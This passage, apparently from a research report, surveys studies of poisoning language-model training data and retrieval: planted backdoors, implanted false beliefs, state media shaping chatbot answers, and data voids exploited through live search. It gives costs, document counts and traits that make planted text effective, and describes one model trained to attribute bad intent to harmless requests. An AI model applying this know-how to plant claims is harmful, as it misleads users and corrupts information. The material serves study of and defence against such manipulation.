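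Noise is also easier to produce than a coherent false account. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents and whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

A groomer can get closer to the trigger's advantage by inventing a subject, such as a secret programme with a made-up name. Nobody else has written about it, so the planted pages may be the only text about it that the model is trained on. But few users would ask about the programme unless its name had already spread by other means. The figure of 250 might not hold for an invented subject either, but the reasoning behind it would.

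### Planting false answers without a trigger

Before the work on document counts, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* whether planted text could change a model's answers for every user, with no trigger in the question. They called this belief manipulation. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The planted text was a set of short dialogues about 50 product comparisons, such as HP against Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. The planted answers to the factual comparisons were always false.

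The researchers then put the models through post-training and asked new questions about the same comparisons. The poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did. One, with 7 billion parameters, generated the answer that Texas has a smaller area than California. Ordinary post-training did not remove the effect, but it included no examples meant to correct these claims.

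The 0.1% share came to 100 million tokens, or about a million for each comparison if the researchers divided the text evenly. They had written only 40 training questions per comparison, so the same short dialogues must have appeared many times. A developer's deduplication would have removed most of the repeats. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, the same share would be ten billion tokens, more than five years of the Pravda network's output at the American Sunlight Project's estimated rate. The paper's much lower figure of 0.001% applies only to a gibberish backdoor.

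In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) directly varied the balance of true and false text. They used continued pretraining, which means training a finished model further on new documents and costs far less than starting from scratch. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The new text covered 52 items of general knowledge, such as the fastest animal and the capital of France, in the style of news, forum posts, encyclopedias and academic writing.

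| False versions, as a share of the new text | Answers that gave the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

These results roughly follow the frequency of the false text, and 25–35% of answers were too unclear to count either way. The paper's abstract reports more than 55% for the range from 50% to 100%, which does not match the paper's results for 50%. The percentages also differ from an ordinary poison share because the new text contained only these facts. Few answers changed when one statement in ten was false, and a groomer would struggle to produce a tenth of everything written about a major war.

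The models' answers often stayed the same for long periods and then changed suddenly, so a developer who tested a model halfway through training might find nothing wrong. The falsehoods carried over only partly between languages. When the researchers asked in Russian about facts they had corrupted in English, the models gave fewer correct answers, but they gave unclear replies more often than the planted one. That gives a groomer some reason to publish in each language separately, as the Pravda network does.

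### How much text a lasting claim needs

A model may repeat a planted answer but drop it as soon as someone objects. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested belief depth, which is how far a model treats an implanted claim like a fact it learned in ordinary training. The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B, a finished Meta model with 70 billion parameters. For each fact, another language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama on the result.

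One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The test questions included practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. For most of the facts, the trained model used the planted claim in such tasks and defended it through four turns of argument with another model. Telling the trained model that its recent training had contained something false made little difference.

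Claims that contradicted basic knowledge took hold less firmly. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim predicted fairly well how firmly the claim would take hold. This suggests that a plausible story about a recent event is easier to plant than a denial of a basic fact.

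The models typically began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The expense would deter hardly anyone, since generating the full 40,000 documents for one fact cost between $16 and $80, depending on which model wrote them.

Slocum and colleagues also examined which features of the documents mattered:

- Documents that stated the claim directly and agreed with one another worked much better than vague or inconsistent ones. Realism mattered less.
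- Greater variety made little difference to direct questions, but greatly improved the model's use of the claim in tasks where the question didn't mention it.
- Replacing invented people and institutions with famous ones, or removing them altogether, had no strong effect.
- Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the claim somewhat on some tests.

If the result about famous names holds for pretraining, a groomer gains less from attaching such names to text than a propagandist writing for people does. But almost nothing in these documents contradicted the planted claim. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that when sources disagree, a model may well learn to give more weight to the kind that is usually right.

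In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to accept any statement placed in a special tag in its prompt. Each training document came with a tag stating the false fact it described. The test used facts the model had never trained on, and counted the answers that relied on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag. The paper's table reports these results, so it doesn't measure how much planted text is needed to influence a model.

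| Training documents for each of 40 facts | Answers that relied on a new fact without mentioning the tag |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.32 |

The paper's text gives the figure of 0.08 for one document per fact, but its table gives it for the untrained model. The rise from 0.08 to 0.32 measures how well the model learned a general habit of accepting what the tag contained, not how many articles it would take to plant one particular claim in the weights.

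In a side experiment, Sutradhar and Roger trained models on 10,000 documents about a single false fact, and these models became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. Planting text on that scale may therefore cause damage that a developer can notice without knowing which claim to look for.

A groomer may care more about spreading a general outlook than any one fact, and much of the Pravda network's output is ordinary news with a slant. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) studied the effect of training on an outlook by generating thousands of documents that portray most AI chatbot users as wanting to exploit others. They trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on mixtures of these documents and web text. When the documents made up 1% of the training tokens, the model endorsed this view of users in 64.4% of tests, compared with 13.3%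 after training on web text alone.

The outlook also spread beyond the subject of the documents. After training on the hostile documents alone, the model expressed less trust in people generally and attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests. Models trained on any of three kinder or more neutral portrayals of users did this for at most 2%. A slant can evidently affect answers that no fact-checker would think to test. But an outlook on Russia or NATO would be much harder to instill, because a model has probably read little that contradicts a given view of chatbot users' motives and far more that contradicts a given view of those subjects.

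### From a false answer to a false story

Auditors usually test a model by asking about the planted claim. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared models' answers to such questions with their behavior when a decision depended on the fact. The researchers trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained matching models with true statements in the same positions to separate the effect of falsehood from that of extra training.

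On direct tests, models trained on false claims about capitals scored the false capital above the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. The researchers then used a game with eight city cards. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a certain group of four cards, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose a card. Training on the false claims raised the rate of choosing the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 1.1% to 2.8%.

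The gap may come partly from narrow wording, since a model trained to finish one kind of sentence is poorly prepared for questions about groups of cities. But direct tests don't always exaggerate the damage. After 500 false statements per fact, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, yet some of its game choices for those countries shifted to the false capital.

The researchers also used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts had said that police in New South Wales arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police said they had taken legal action against 183 people and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers further trained a Qwen3.5 model on data that included 100 short passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the tokens. They trained other copies of the model on corrected versions of the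 posts or on neutral text.

When asked for summaries and briefings about the fires, the models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Most of the prompts didn't mention arson. Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the number of arrests as 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13, so an auditor who searched for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers.

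In a follow-up, the researchers changed the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but said "arrests for arson" led to false arrest claims in 7 of 12 answers. Passages with the inflated number but accurate legal wording led to none. The samples are small, but the difference appeared in all three training runs. When a campaign like the Pravda network's plants a story, a model may retain who did what to whom, while the details vary from one answer to the next.

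Articles that debunk a claim may also spread it. Kumar and colleagues cite research by Mayne and others that found models can adopt claims even when the training documents mark them as false. Debunking can still be useful because it also puts the correct account into the data. A fact-checker who states the true version in full, several times and in plain words, gives the model more to learn from than one who mainly repeats the falsehood and labels it wrong.

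### Whether the truth undoes the damage

A developer who discovers a planted claim may not be able to remove it by training the model further on ordinary text. In a test by Tian and Rizoiu, the number of answers giving false capitals rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 after 2,048 further training steps on text that didn't mention the countries concerned. Models do forget facts during long training runs, but clean text on other subjects contains nothing that directly contradicts the false claim.

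Training on true statements worked much better, at least on direct questions. In the harsher version of the experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones. After correction, the model preferred the right capital in 96.4–100% of direct tests but picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than guessing among eight cards. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same corrective training.

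The corrected model's yes-or-no answers had become close to random, even on questions where the true and false capitals would give the same answer. The false capitals came up on only 25 of 825 boards, so the model was not still relying on them. The training had damaged its ability to use the facts, and restoring the facts did not repair that ability.

In a milder version, the researchers added false statements alongside the true ones. Correction then restored the direct answers to 98.8%, while accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. Grooming is more like this version, because a propagandist can add pages to the web but can't remove everyone else's. Correction would therefore probably work better against grooming than the 10.8% result suggests. However, only one model, tested in three runs, produced correction results that support firm comparisons. With Llama and Gemma models, the corrective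 training also hurt copies that had never been trained on false statements.

### What this leaves open about the largest models

The experiments differ most in how much true text the planted claim had to compete with:

| Experiment | Parameters | Training | Planted text for each claim or habit | Opposing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 0.6–13 billion | From scratch | 250 documents | None after the trigger |
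| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6–7 billion | From scratch | About 1 million tokens | Whatever ordinary web text contained |
| Churina and colleagues | 0.5–7 billion | Continued | 10–100% of roughly 900 short texts | The rest of those texts |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | 0.5–48 billion | Continued | 1,000 statements | None added in the main test |
| Slocum and colleagues | 70 billion | Continued | 2,000–10,000 documents | Almost none |
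| Kumar and colleagues | 32 billion | Continued | 1% of tokens | Almost none |

Experiments that use continued pretraining probably make planting look easier than it is. The model trains on the planted text last, in concentrated form, with little further training that could weaken its effect. In ordinary pretraining, the same pages would be scattered among trillions of tokens, and post-training would follow. However, these experiments start with a finished model that has already learned the true answer, which could make planting harder. A new model may encounter both versions at about the same time.

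A larger model could be more or less susceptible to planted text. It usually trains on more text, which gives planted claims about well-known subjects more competition, but it also learns more from each document. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted claims were at least as deep in larger models as in smaller ones. They also found that giving a reasoning model more time to think before it answered barely reduced its reliance on the false claims. They stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning, after which the model mostly repeated itself. Current frontier models can reason productively for much longer, so the result may not apply to them.

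Most of these researchers also put the planted text directly into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* criticises earlier poisoning research for using established sources such as Wikipedia and ignoring what happens when developers clean their data. It introduces HalfLife, a method for estimating how much injected text remains after crawling and filtering. Researchers need such an estimate to work out how many pages a groomer would have to publish to match the number of documents planted in an experiment.

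Estimates of how long the Pravda network would need to publish enough text to plant a claim vary widely. If the 10,000 documents that worked on Llama 3.3 70B were also enough in pretraining, the network could publish them in a day. If poison had to make up 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus, it would need more than five years. The first estimate does not account for competing text or filters. The second holds only if a claim about one small town requires more planted text whenever the rest of the corpus grows.

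A better test would train a large model from scratch on filtered web text and plant harmless false claims on subjects with known amounts of true coverage. After normal post-training, researchers could measure the ratio of false to true pages at which the model's answers changed. Zhang and colleagues have similarly suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors in their large training runs. A company already training a model could add a few dozen invented facts about obscure villages at almost no extra cost.

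## What state media in training data shows about real models

For years the Chinese government has sent newspapers scripts to print, and other websites have repeated the wording. Companies that train language models on the Chinese web have collected a good deal of this text. This case is less controlled than the experiments with planted facts but more realistic, because the models are commercial products and the state's text is mixed in with millions of other pages.

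In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues used six studies to trace state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts or selects, from newspapers to chatbot answers. One of their two collections has 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that, according to earlier research, party and commercial newspapers printed on instructions from China's central government. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

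### State text in a training set

The researchers looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training set of 6.3 trillion tokens that its makers cleaned and deduplicated from Common Crawl data. They scored each pair of documents on shared five-word sequences, the units that Tilde uses for deduplication. If no sequence occurs twice in a document, the score is

shared sequences ÷ √(a × b)

where a and b are the numbers of sequences in the two documents. The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents of 500 sequences each reach it by sharing 100. A web page of 2,000 sequences has to share 200 with a 500-sequence article, or 40% of the article. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold and judged 86% and 95% of them to involve copying, either from each other or from a common source.

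About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The rate was higher for pages about politics, from 3% to 24% depending on which leader or institution the page named. For pages about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Most of the matched pages behind the 24% figure share only passages with the state text, and many combine several unrelated items, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of the pages naming some leader are propaganda articles. Waight and colleagues think the most common reason for a match is that standard official language has spread across the Chinese internet. A company's page about a party congress can therefore match without anyone having copied a scripted article.

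Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news domains. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, as well as a site for reading fiction. Together, the ten supplied only about 21,000 documents. A developer who blocked China's official news sites would still collect most of this text.

On their project website, Waight and colleagues describe the match rate as roughly 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia, but that figure compares state text found anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own domain. When they searched CulturaX for Wikipedia's text using the same matching method, the ratio was about 12, which is a fairer comparison and still a large difference.

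### What commercial models can recite

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether five of their models could recite state text. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state collections and about as many typical of other pages in CulturaX. Each model received the first ten words and had to supply the rest. A phrase counted as memorised if the model's ending differed from the real one by less than 40%, measured in character changes.

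The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary web phrases. A stricter limit of 20% roughly halved the rates.

Many of the state phrases are slogans, such as a sentence that goes from Xi Jinping's thought to the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences". Such phrases might be easy for a model to finish. The researchers checked this by counting how many different endings each opening had in a sample of CulturaX. Only 6% of the state openings had a single ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, so the state phrases were harder to guess. But a model could still have learned a slogan from a court notice or a critic's blog rather than a scripted article.

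In a second test, the researchers took three random sentences from each of 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, and gave the models the first half of each passage. The five models produced 50 near-copies of 37 different passages, 26 of them from Claude Opus. One passage, about training legal staff to be loyal to the party, the state, the people and the law, was reproduced exactly. Other matches are weaker evidence. For example, the second half of a passage about the launch of the Tianzhou-1 cargo spacecraft repeats the first, so the model could have copied it from the prompt. The stronger matches show that these models had trained on some of the articles, but they don't show how many.

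### Training on three kinds of Chinese text

To test how such text affects a model, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13b, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters whose original training data included very little Chinese. They trained three versions, each on a different collection, and then used the same set of mostly English examples to train all three to answer questions. The table also gives each version's answer to one question, asked in Chinese after all the training was complete.

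| Added text | How the researchers chose it | "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted news | Articles that newspapers printed on government instructions | No, China is a democratic country |
| Other news from state-controlled newspapers | Same topics, years and lengths as the scripted articles | No, the political system is a hybrid |
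| General Chinese web text | CulturaX pages with little or no overlap with state text, of similar length | Yes, an autocratic state under the Communist Party |

GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of the original Llama. After 6,400 training examples, the version trained on scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Those examples contained at most 3.3 million tokens, which is within the range that Slocum and colleagues used to plant a single false fact.

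All three collections made the answers more favourable. Waight and colleagues found the largest effect for scripted news, then for other state-controlled news, then for general Chinese text. The comparison between the two kinds of news is more convincing than the one with general text, because the news topics were similar. But it isolates the effect of a government script, not of state control, because both kinds came from state-controlled newspapers. The researchers matched the general web text only by length, so much of it presumably had nothing to do with politics, which may explain some of its weaker effect. A collection of independent Chinese-language journalism would have made a more useful comparison.

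An anonymous referee for *Nature* objected that commercial models train on propaganda mixed with neutral and opposing material, while this small model trained almost entirely on propaganda. The researchers replied that state text makes up a large part of CulturaX's pages on sensitive subjects. That is true, but even with a 24% match rate, most of those pages did not match state text, whereas every page in the scripted collection came from the government. The small model also saw the added text late in training, as in other experiments with continued pretraining.

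The results held up with a newer model, Llama 3.1, but the effect was smaller when the researchers translated the question-answering examples into Chinese. Companies that sell chatbots to Chinese speakers presumably do some post-training in Chinese, so the experiment may overstate how much of the effect remains in a finished product. The paper presents the result as a plausible mechanism, not as an estimate of how much commercial models have changed.

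### The same question in Chinese and English

If state text in the training data influences commercial models, they should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The researchers put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages, such as whether the National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp". They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and nine research assistants chose the answer more favourable to its subject. On average, 75.3% chose the answer GPT-3.5 had originally written in Chinese. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

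The researchers then used language models as judges to cover more questions and more models:

| Model | Chinese answer judged more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The larger model from each company had the bigger gap. Answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear preference, so the models were not simply more polite in Chinese. Several also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which would fit the influence of a press that treats both governments gently.

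These percentages count how often one answer beat the other, not by how much. A model whose Chinese answer was always very slightly warmer would score 100%. They also don't show which answer was more accurate. English-language writing about China has its own slant, so a gap between answers in two languages could come from slant in either one.

The researchers wrote the questions in this test themselves, and some were blunter than anything most people would ask. So they repeated the test with 822 real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models were again more favourable in Chinese.

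In a sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, 47% of users wanted the chatbot to write something, often a school essay or a document for work, and 30% wanted information or an opinion. A student who needs an essay on the party congress may well want the official language, so the model's slant misleads that student less than it misleads someone who asks whether local elections are fair.

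For comparison, the researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, made by a Chinese company subject to Chinese regulation. Its answers were more pro-China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. Regulating the developer evidently gives a government more consistent results than only influencing the training text.

### Thirty-seven countries and newer models

China could be a special case, so the last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their language. The researchers asked models about each country, its institutions and its leaders in English and in the local language, then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders. The less free the press, the more the models favoured the government when answering in the local language. In the countries with the freest press, Claude models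 showed little difference between languages, while GPT models were somewhat more critical in the local one.

The pattern held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish, and mostly held when they used Chinese. Other measures of media freedom gave similar results. They also asked about the United States and China in all the local languages, and generally did not find the same pattern. If a model were merely less critical in Tajik or Turkmen, it should have described every government more favorably in those languages. The differences were much smaller for questions about named leaders, particularly with Claude, probably because it avoids judging politicians.

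OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all the tested models, some of which date from 2023. Waight and colleagues therefore repeated the recitation test, the comparison between Chinese and English, and the international audit on the newest models available at publication. They present the results as interactive charts on the project website.

The main findings held for the newer models, which were all still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The newer models also completed state phrases far more often than the old ones, which shows that two years of safety work and better data cleaning haven't removed the state text already there. The increase doesn't show that companies are collecting more of it, because larger models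 memorise more of everything.

### Why the language matters

What a model learns in one language carries over only partly to others, as Churina and colleagues found with English and Russian. Chinese and English text break down into different tokens, and earlier research found that some weights matter mainly for particular groups of languages. In the Llama experiment, scripted news in simplified Chinese also shifted answers in other languages and in traditional Chinese. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, followed by Korean and then English.

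A government therefore gains most from dominating the text in its own language, especially if few people use that language elsewhere. Spanish training data can include newspapers from 21 countries, but Turkmen training data contains little besides text published in Turkmenistan, which has one of the world's most restrictive media systems. Researchers use the term "language exclusivity" for the share of a language's speakers who live in one country.

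Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have most influence under three conditions:

- It produces a critical mass of text on a subject.
- It phrases its key ideas consistently, which makes them easier to learn.
- Its language is under-represented in training data and largely confined to one country.

China meets the first two conditions better than almost any other country. It meets the third less well, because about 71% of Chinese speakers live in mainland China, barely above the study's threshold, and CulturaX alone holds 189 million Chinese documents. Countries with smaller languages meet the third condition better, but their governments may publish too little to meet the first.

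The researchers also tested the idea on a subject without propaganda, the ages at which children should be vaccinated. Health ministries publish this advice in standard wording, and no other official source in the country competes with them. The researchers asked three models, in the main language of each of 59 countries, when a child should receive doses for which the national advice differs from the American schedule. They estimate that GPT-4o gave the national answer about 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and about 17% of the time for one with 98%.

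Exclusivity seems to help, then, but even for these doses the models gave the American age in 51% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. This was not always a mistake, because the questions didn't mention a country. Still, when a question also has a standard answer in English, the much larger volume of English text can outweigh a ministry's advice, even if the ministry controls nearly everything official in its own language.

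### How much of the gap state media explains

The researchers argue that no single study is conclusive but that state control of the media best explains all six together. The evidence for some influence is strong. State text is in the training sets, commercial models can recite it, and training on it moves answers in the expected direction. The size of the effect is less certain, because the audits of commercial models had nothing to compare them with and the controlled experiment used Llama rather than a commercial model. These results don't show how much of GPT-4o's 84% would remain if OpenAI had removed every matching page.

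Some of the pro-government slant in models' Chinese answers would surely exist without state media. General Chinese web text made Llama more favourable to the government even after the researchers had removed everything resembling their state media collections. Some of that is ordinary national feeling, which people express in every language. A model may also adapt to its apparent audience, giving gentler answers about China to someone writing in Chinese. Companies do much of their post-training in English, so habits such as giving both sides of a dispute may carry over unevenly to other languages.

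However, the government also partly shapes the text that remains after scripted articles are removed, because censors delete criticism and writers leave it out to avoid trouble. This makes it harder to distinguish state influence from ordinary differences between languages. A search for copied passages can only find text the state has added, though what it has removed may matter as much.

The international result has the same problem. Countries without a free press also tend to differ from the others in wealth, how much they publish online and how foreigners write about them. Part of the correlation may come from countries with a freer press, where competing newspapers criticize their own governments and models learn from that too. The result also depends heavily on a few countries, since only ten of the 37 are in the two least free categories, and the ways the state influences the press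 differ greatly among those ten, from Turkmenistan to India.

Comparing answers in simplified and traditional characters could separate some of these explanations, because Taiwan has a free press that uses traditional characters. If mainland propaganda causes the gap, commercial models should be less favourable to Beijing when prompted in traditional characters and Taiwanese vocabulary, whereas if the cause is something about Chinese in general, the script should make little difference. The test would probably understate the influence of propaganda, because much of the effect carried over from one script to the other in the Llama experiment.

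### What this means for deliberate grooming

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintended. The dates support this view, since the scripted articles appeared between 2012 and 2022 and ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of that period. Officials wrote the articles for Chinese readers, so the articles don't count as grooming.

Press coverage has tended to treat the two subjects together. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes a NewsGuard editor on foreign outlets that set out to infect AI models, and presents the *Nature* findings as further evidence of a polluted information supply. He reports that the researchers don't suspect deliberate manipulation. But his closing advice to expect a chatbot to "parrot propaganda" goes further than the results, which show that answers were more favourable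 in one language than in another.

The findings suggest that developers' filters, the size of the corpus and post-training don't together neutralise text from a publisher as large as the Chinese state. This removes one reason to doubt that grooming through training data can work.

We can learn little from this about a smaller campaign. The English-language Pravda site accounts for about 0.004% of English pages in Common Crawl, while the share of Chinese documents in CulturaX that match state text is roughly 400 times as large. The comparison is crude, because one figure includes partial copies in a cleaned dataset and the other covers whole pages in a raw one, but better data would hardly close a gap that wide. The Pravda network also can't order newspapers to print its articles or delete what its opponents write. In English, French or German it competes with a large and mostly hostile press.

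A grooming campaign has a better chance of working in languages with little text. By running machine-translated sites in languages such as Welsh and Basque, it could publish enough text to influence a model without controlling any media, at least on subjects that the local press ignores, such as the details of the war in Ukraine. It is unknown whether any model's answers in those languages have changed.

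Governments that already control their press could deliberately influence language models with very little extra effort. State outlets are often free to read because they don't depend on subscriptions. A ministry that wanted more influence over future models could keep its archives open, keep repeating its preferred wording and publish more in minority languages. An outside observer would have trouble telling that policy from ordinary state publishing.

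## How planted pages reach answers through live web search

Live search is the faster of the two routes into an answer, but it works only if the search software selects the planted page over other pages on the subject. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, notes that most writing about AI and foreign manipulation covers what people add to the web, and far less covers what AI systems retrieve.

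### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks whether Russia has captured a particular Ukrainian village. The model decides whether to search and, if so, writes one or more queries, perhaps just the village's name with a region and a month. If it keeps the user's wording, and the user has picked up a propagandist's phrase, that phrase may steer the search towards the propagandist's pages. If it adds the name of a group that maps the front line, it will get different results.

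The search engine then ranks the pages in its index. Many systems compare the meaning of the query with that of each page and also count matching words, giving rare words more weight. A common weight for a word is ln(N/n), where N is the number of pages in the index and n is the number that contain the word. In an index of ten billion pages, a word on 500 million of them has a weight of 3.0, while a village name on 2,000 of them has a weight of 15.4. A poor page about the village can therefore outrank an excellent one about the war. Search companies also consider a site's reputation, and a planted page on an unknown site often ranks lower as a result.

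Next, software opens some of the top pages, splits them into passages and keeps the few that best fit the question. A page that answers the question in its first sentence has an advantage over a newspaper's daily summary that mentions the village in the fourteenth paragraph.

Finally, the model writes an answer from these passages and from what it learned in training. It can reject the claim, name who made it, or warn that nobody else has reported it. It can also use a page without linking to it. *The Attribution Crisis* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models don't cite all the relevant pages they read, so a user who checks every link may still miss where a claim came from.

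### Data voids

Microsoft researchers Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd developed the idea of the data void in 2018 and 2019 to explain a weakness of search engines. Most voids do no harm because hardly anyone searches for those terms. Problems start when many people search for a term before reliable pages about it exist. Few people outside Texas had looked up the town of Sutherland Springs before a gunman killed more than two dozen people in a church there in November 2017. For the first few hours, few other pages competed with rumours about him in search results.

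A void of that kind closes once reporters cover the topic. Golebiewski and boyd also described voids that manipulators create by coining a phrase, filling the web with pages that use it, and then getting people to search for it. Conspiracy theorists did this with "crisis actor", their term for supposed performers posing as shooting victims. Journalists had no reason to use the phrase until it had spread. Tripodi and Moeller add in *Data Voids and Echo Chambers* that a gap in Wikipedia can leave a void, and that people have exploited such voids for corporate as well as political purposes.

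Inventing an event works much like inventing a phrase. The Russian operation Storm-1516 made up stories that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought specific luxury properties, such as the Vuni Palace hotel and casino in Cyprus. Lawfare reports that when NewsGuard tested ten leading models on these stories, several repeated them as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites. The web has millions of pages about Zelensky, but at first probably only the planted ones connected him with that hotel.

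Fame therefore protects people from planted false claims less than one might expect. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes groups that plant false statements for AI systems to pick up, and reports that DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Newspapers probably had no reason to publish articles denying this, so a search for the claim may have found little that directly contradicted it.

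Planted pages are more likely to reach an answer when few other pages match the question. Suppose a chatbot picks five pages at random from those that closely match, and three of the matching pages are planted. If another 297 pages match, the chance of picking at least one planted page is about 5%. If only three others match, at least two of the five must be planted. Real ranking isn't random, and a good system would put the three honest pages first, but planted pages would still fill the other two places unless the system left them empty.

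Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot's false answer on a topic with little coverage, known as a data void, is a sign of grooming or only of the thin coverage. If someone deliberately created the void to target chatbots, the answer would be a sign of both.

### The language of the question

In Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues' study of Latvia's election, 9.8% of answers in English cited hostile-state sources, a rate between those for Latvian and Russian. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026), which puts the same questions to models in several languages, found Russian state or state-linked media among the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English.

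ISD tested five European languages and found much smaller differences between them. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 12 of 60 results for Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 for French and German. The subject mattered more. Questions about peace talks produced twice as many of these citations as questions about Ukrainian refugees.

These results are compatible. The Russian sources that ISD's Spanish and Italian questions brought up were mostly in English, so switching between these languages did little to change the available pages. A question in Russian draws on a web where state media publish a large share of the pages. Latvian had the lowest rate in the Latvian study despite being a small language, presumably because Latvia's press covers its elections thoroughly. A question in Latvian about a distant Ukrainian village might turn out differently.

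Machine translation makes it easy to spread a claim in many languages before fact-checkers respond. DFRLab found that a fabricated claim, based on a fake Politico story that blamed Europe for Russia's ban on Armenian tomatoes, appeared in 18 languages within 29 hours.

### Pages that look reliable

*Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions for Kremlin-directed disinformation. The files include proposals for Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks, intended to shape how people and AI chatbots understand political issues. The agency is a different operator from the one behind the Pravda network.

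Some experimental evidence suggests that making the pages look respectable helps them influence models. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated 4,800 test cases from false claims based on real news articles and asked seven models to rate each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). They then supplied fabricated evidence, such as invented expert statements. Language models had repeatedly rewritten this evidence to remove obvious conflicts with known facts.

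For the subtlest false claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 without evidence to 3.91 with the most refined evidence. With evidence made by an older, cruder method, the rating was 1.72, lower than with no evidence. Across the models, belief scores rose by 93% on average. In a real search, the fabricated pages would usually appear next to other pages, so the effect should be weaker on a well-covered subject. In a void, where few other pages exist, the experiment is quite close to a real search.

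A publisher may be able to mislead a model with true statements alone. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged true social media posts to suggest a rumour that none of them established, so checking each post for accuracy would not have caught the problem. One feed placed a police officer at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack in Paris and later reported his death, and a model concluded that he had been the first victim. Twelve of the 14 models accepted such rumours in more than 65% of runs.

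### One false claim, from announcement to answer

On 19 July 2026, Russia's defence ministry announced that its troops had "liberated" Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region, and the state outlets TASS and Sputnik carried the statement. According to the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Russia had not taken the village, and the mainstream press had published nothing about the claim. Anyone who searched for news of the supposed capture would find mainly the ministry's statement and copies of it.

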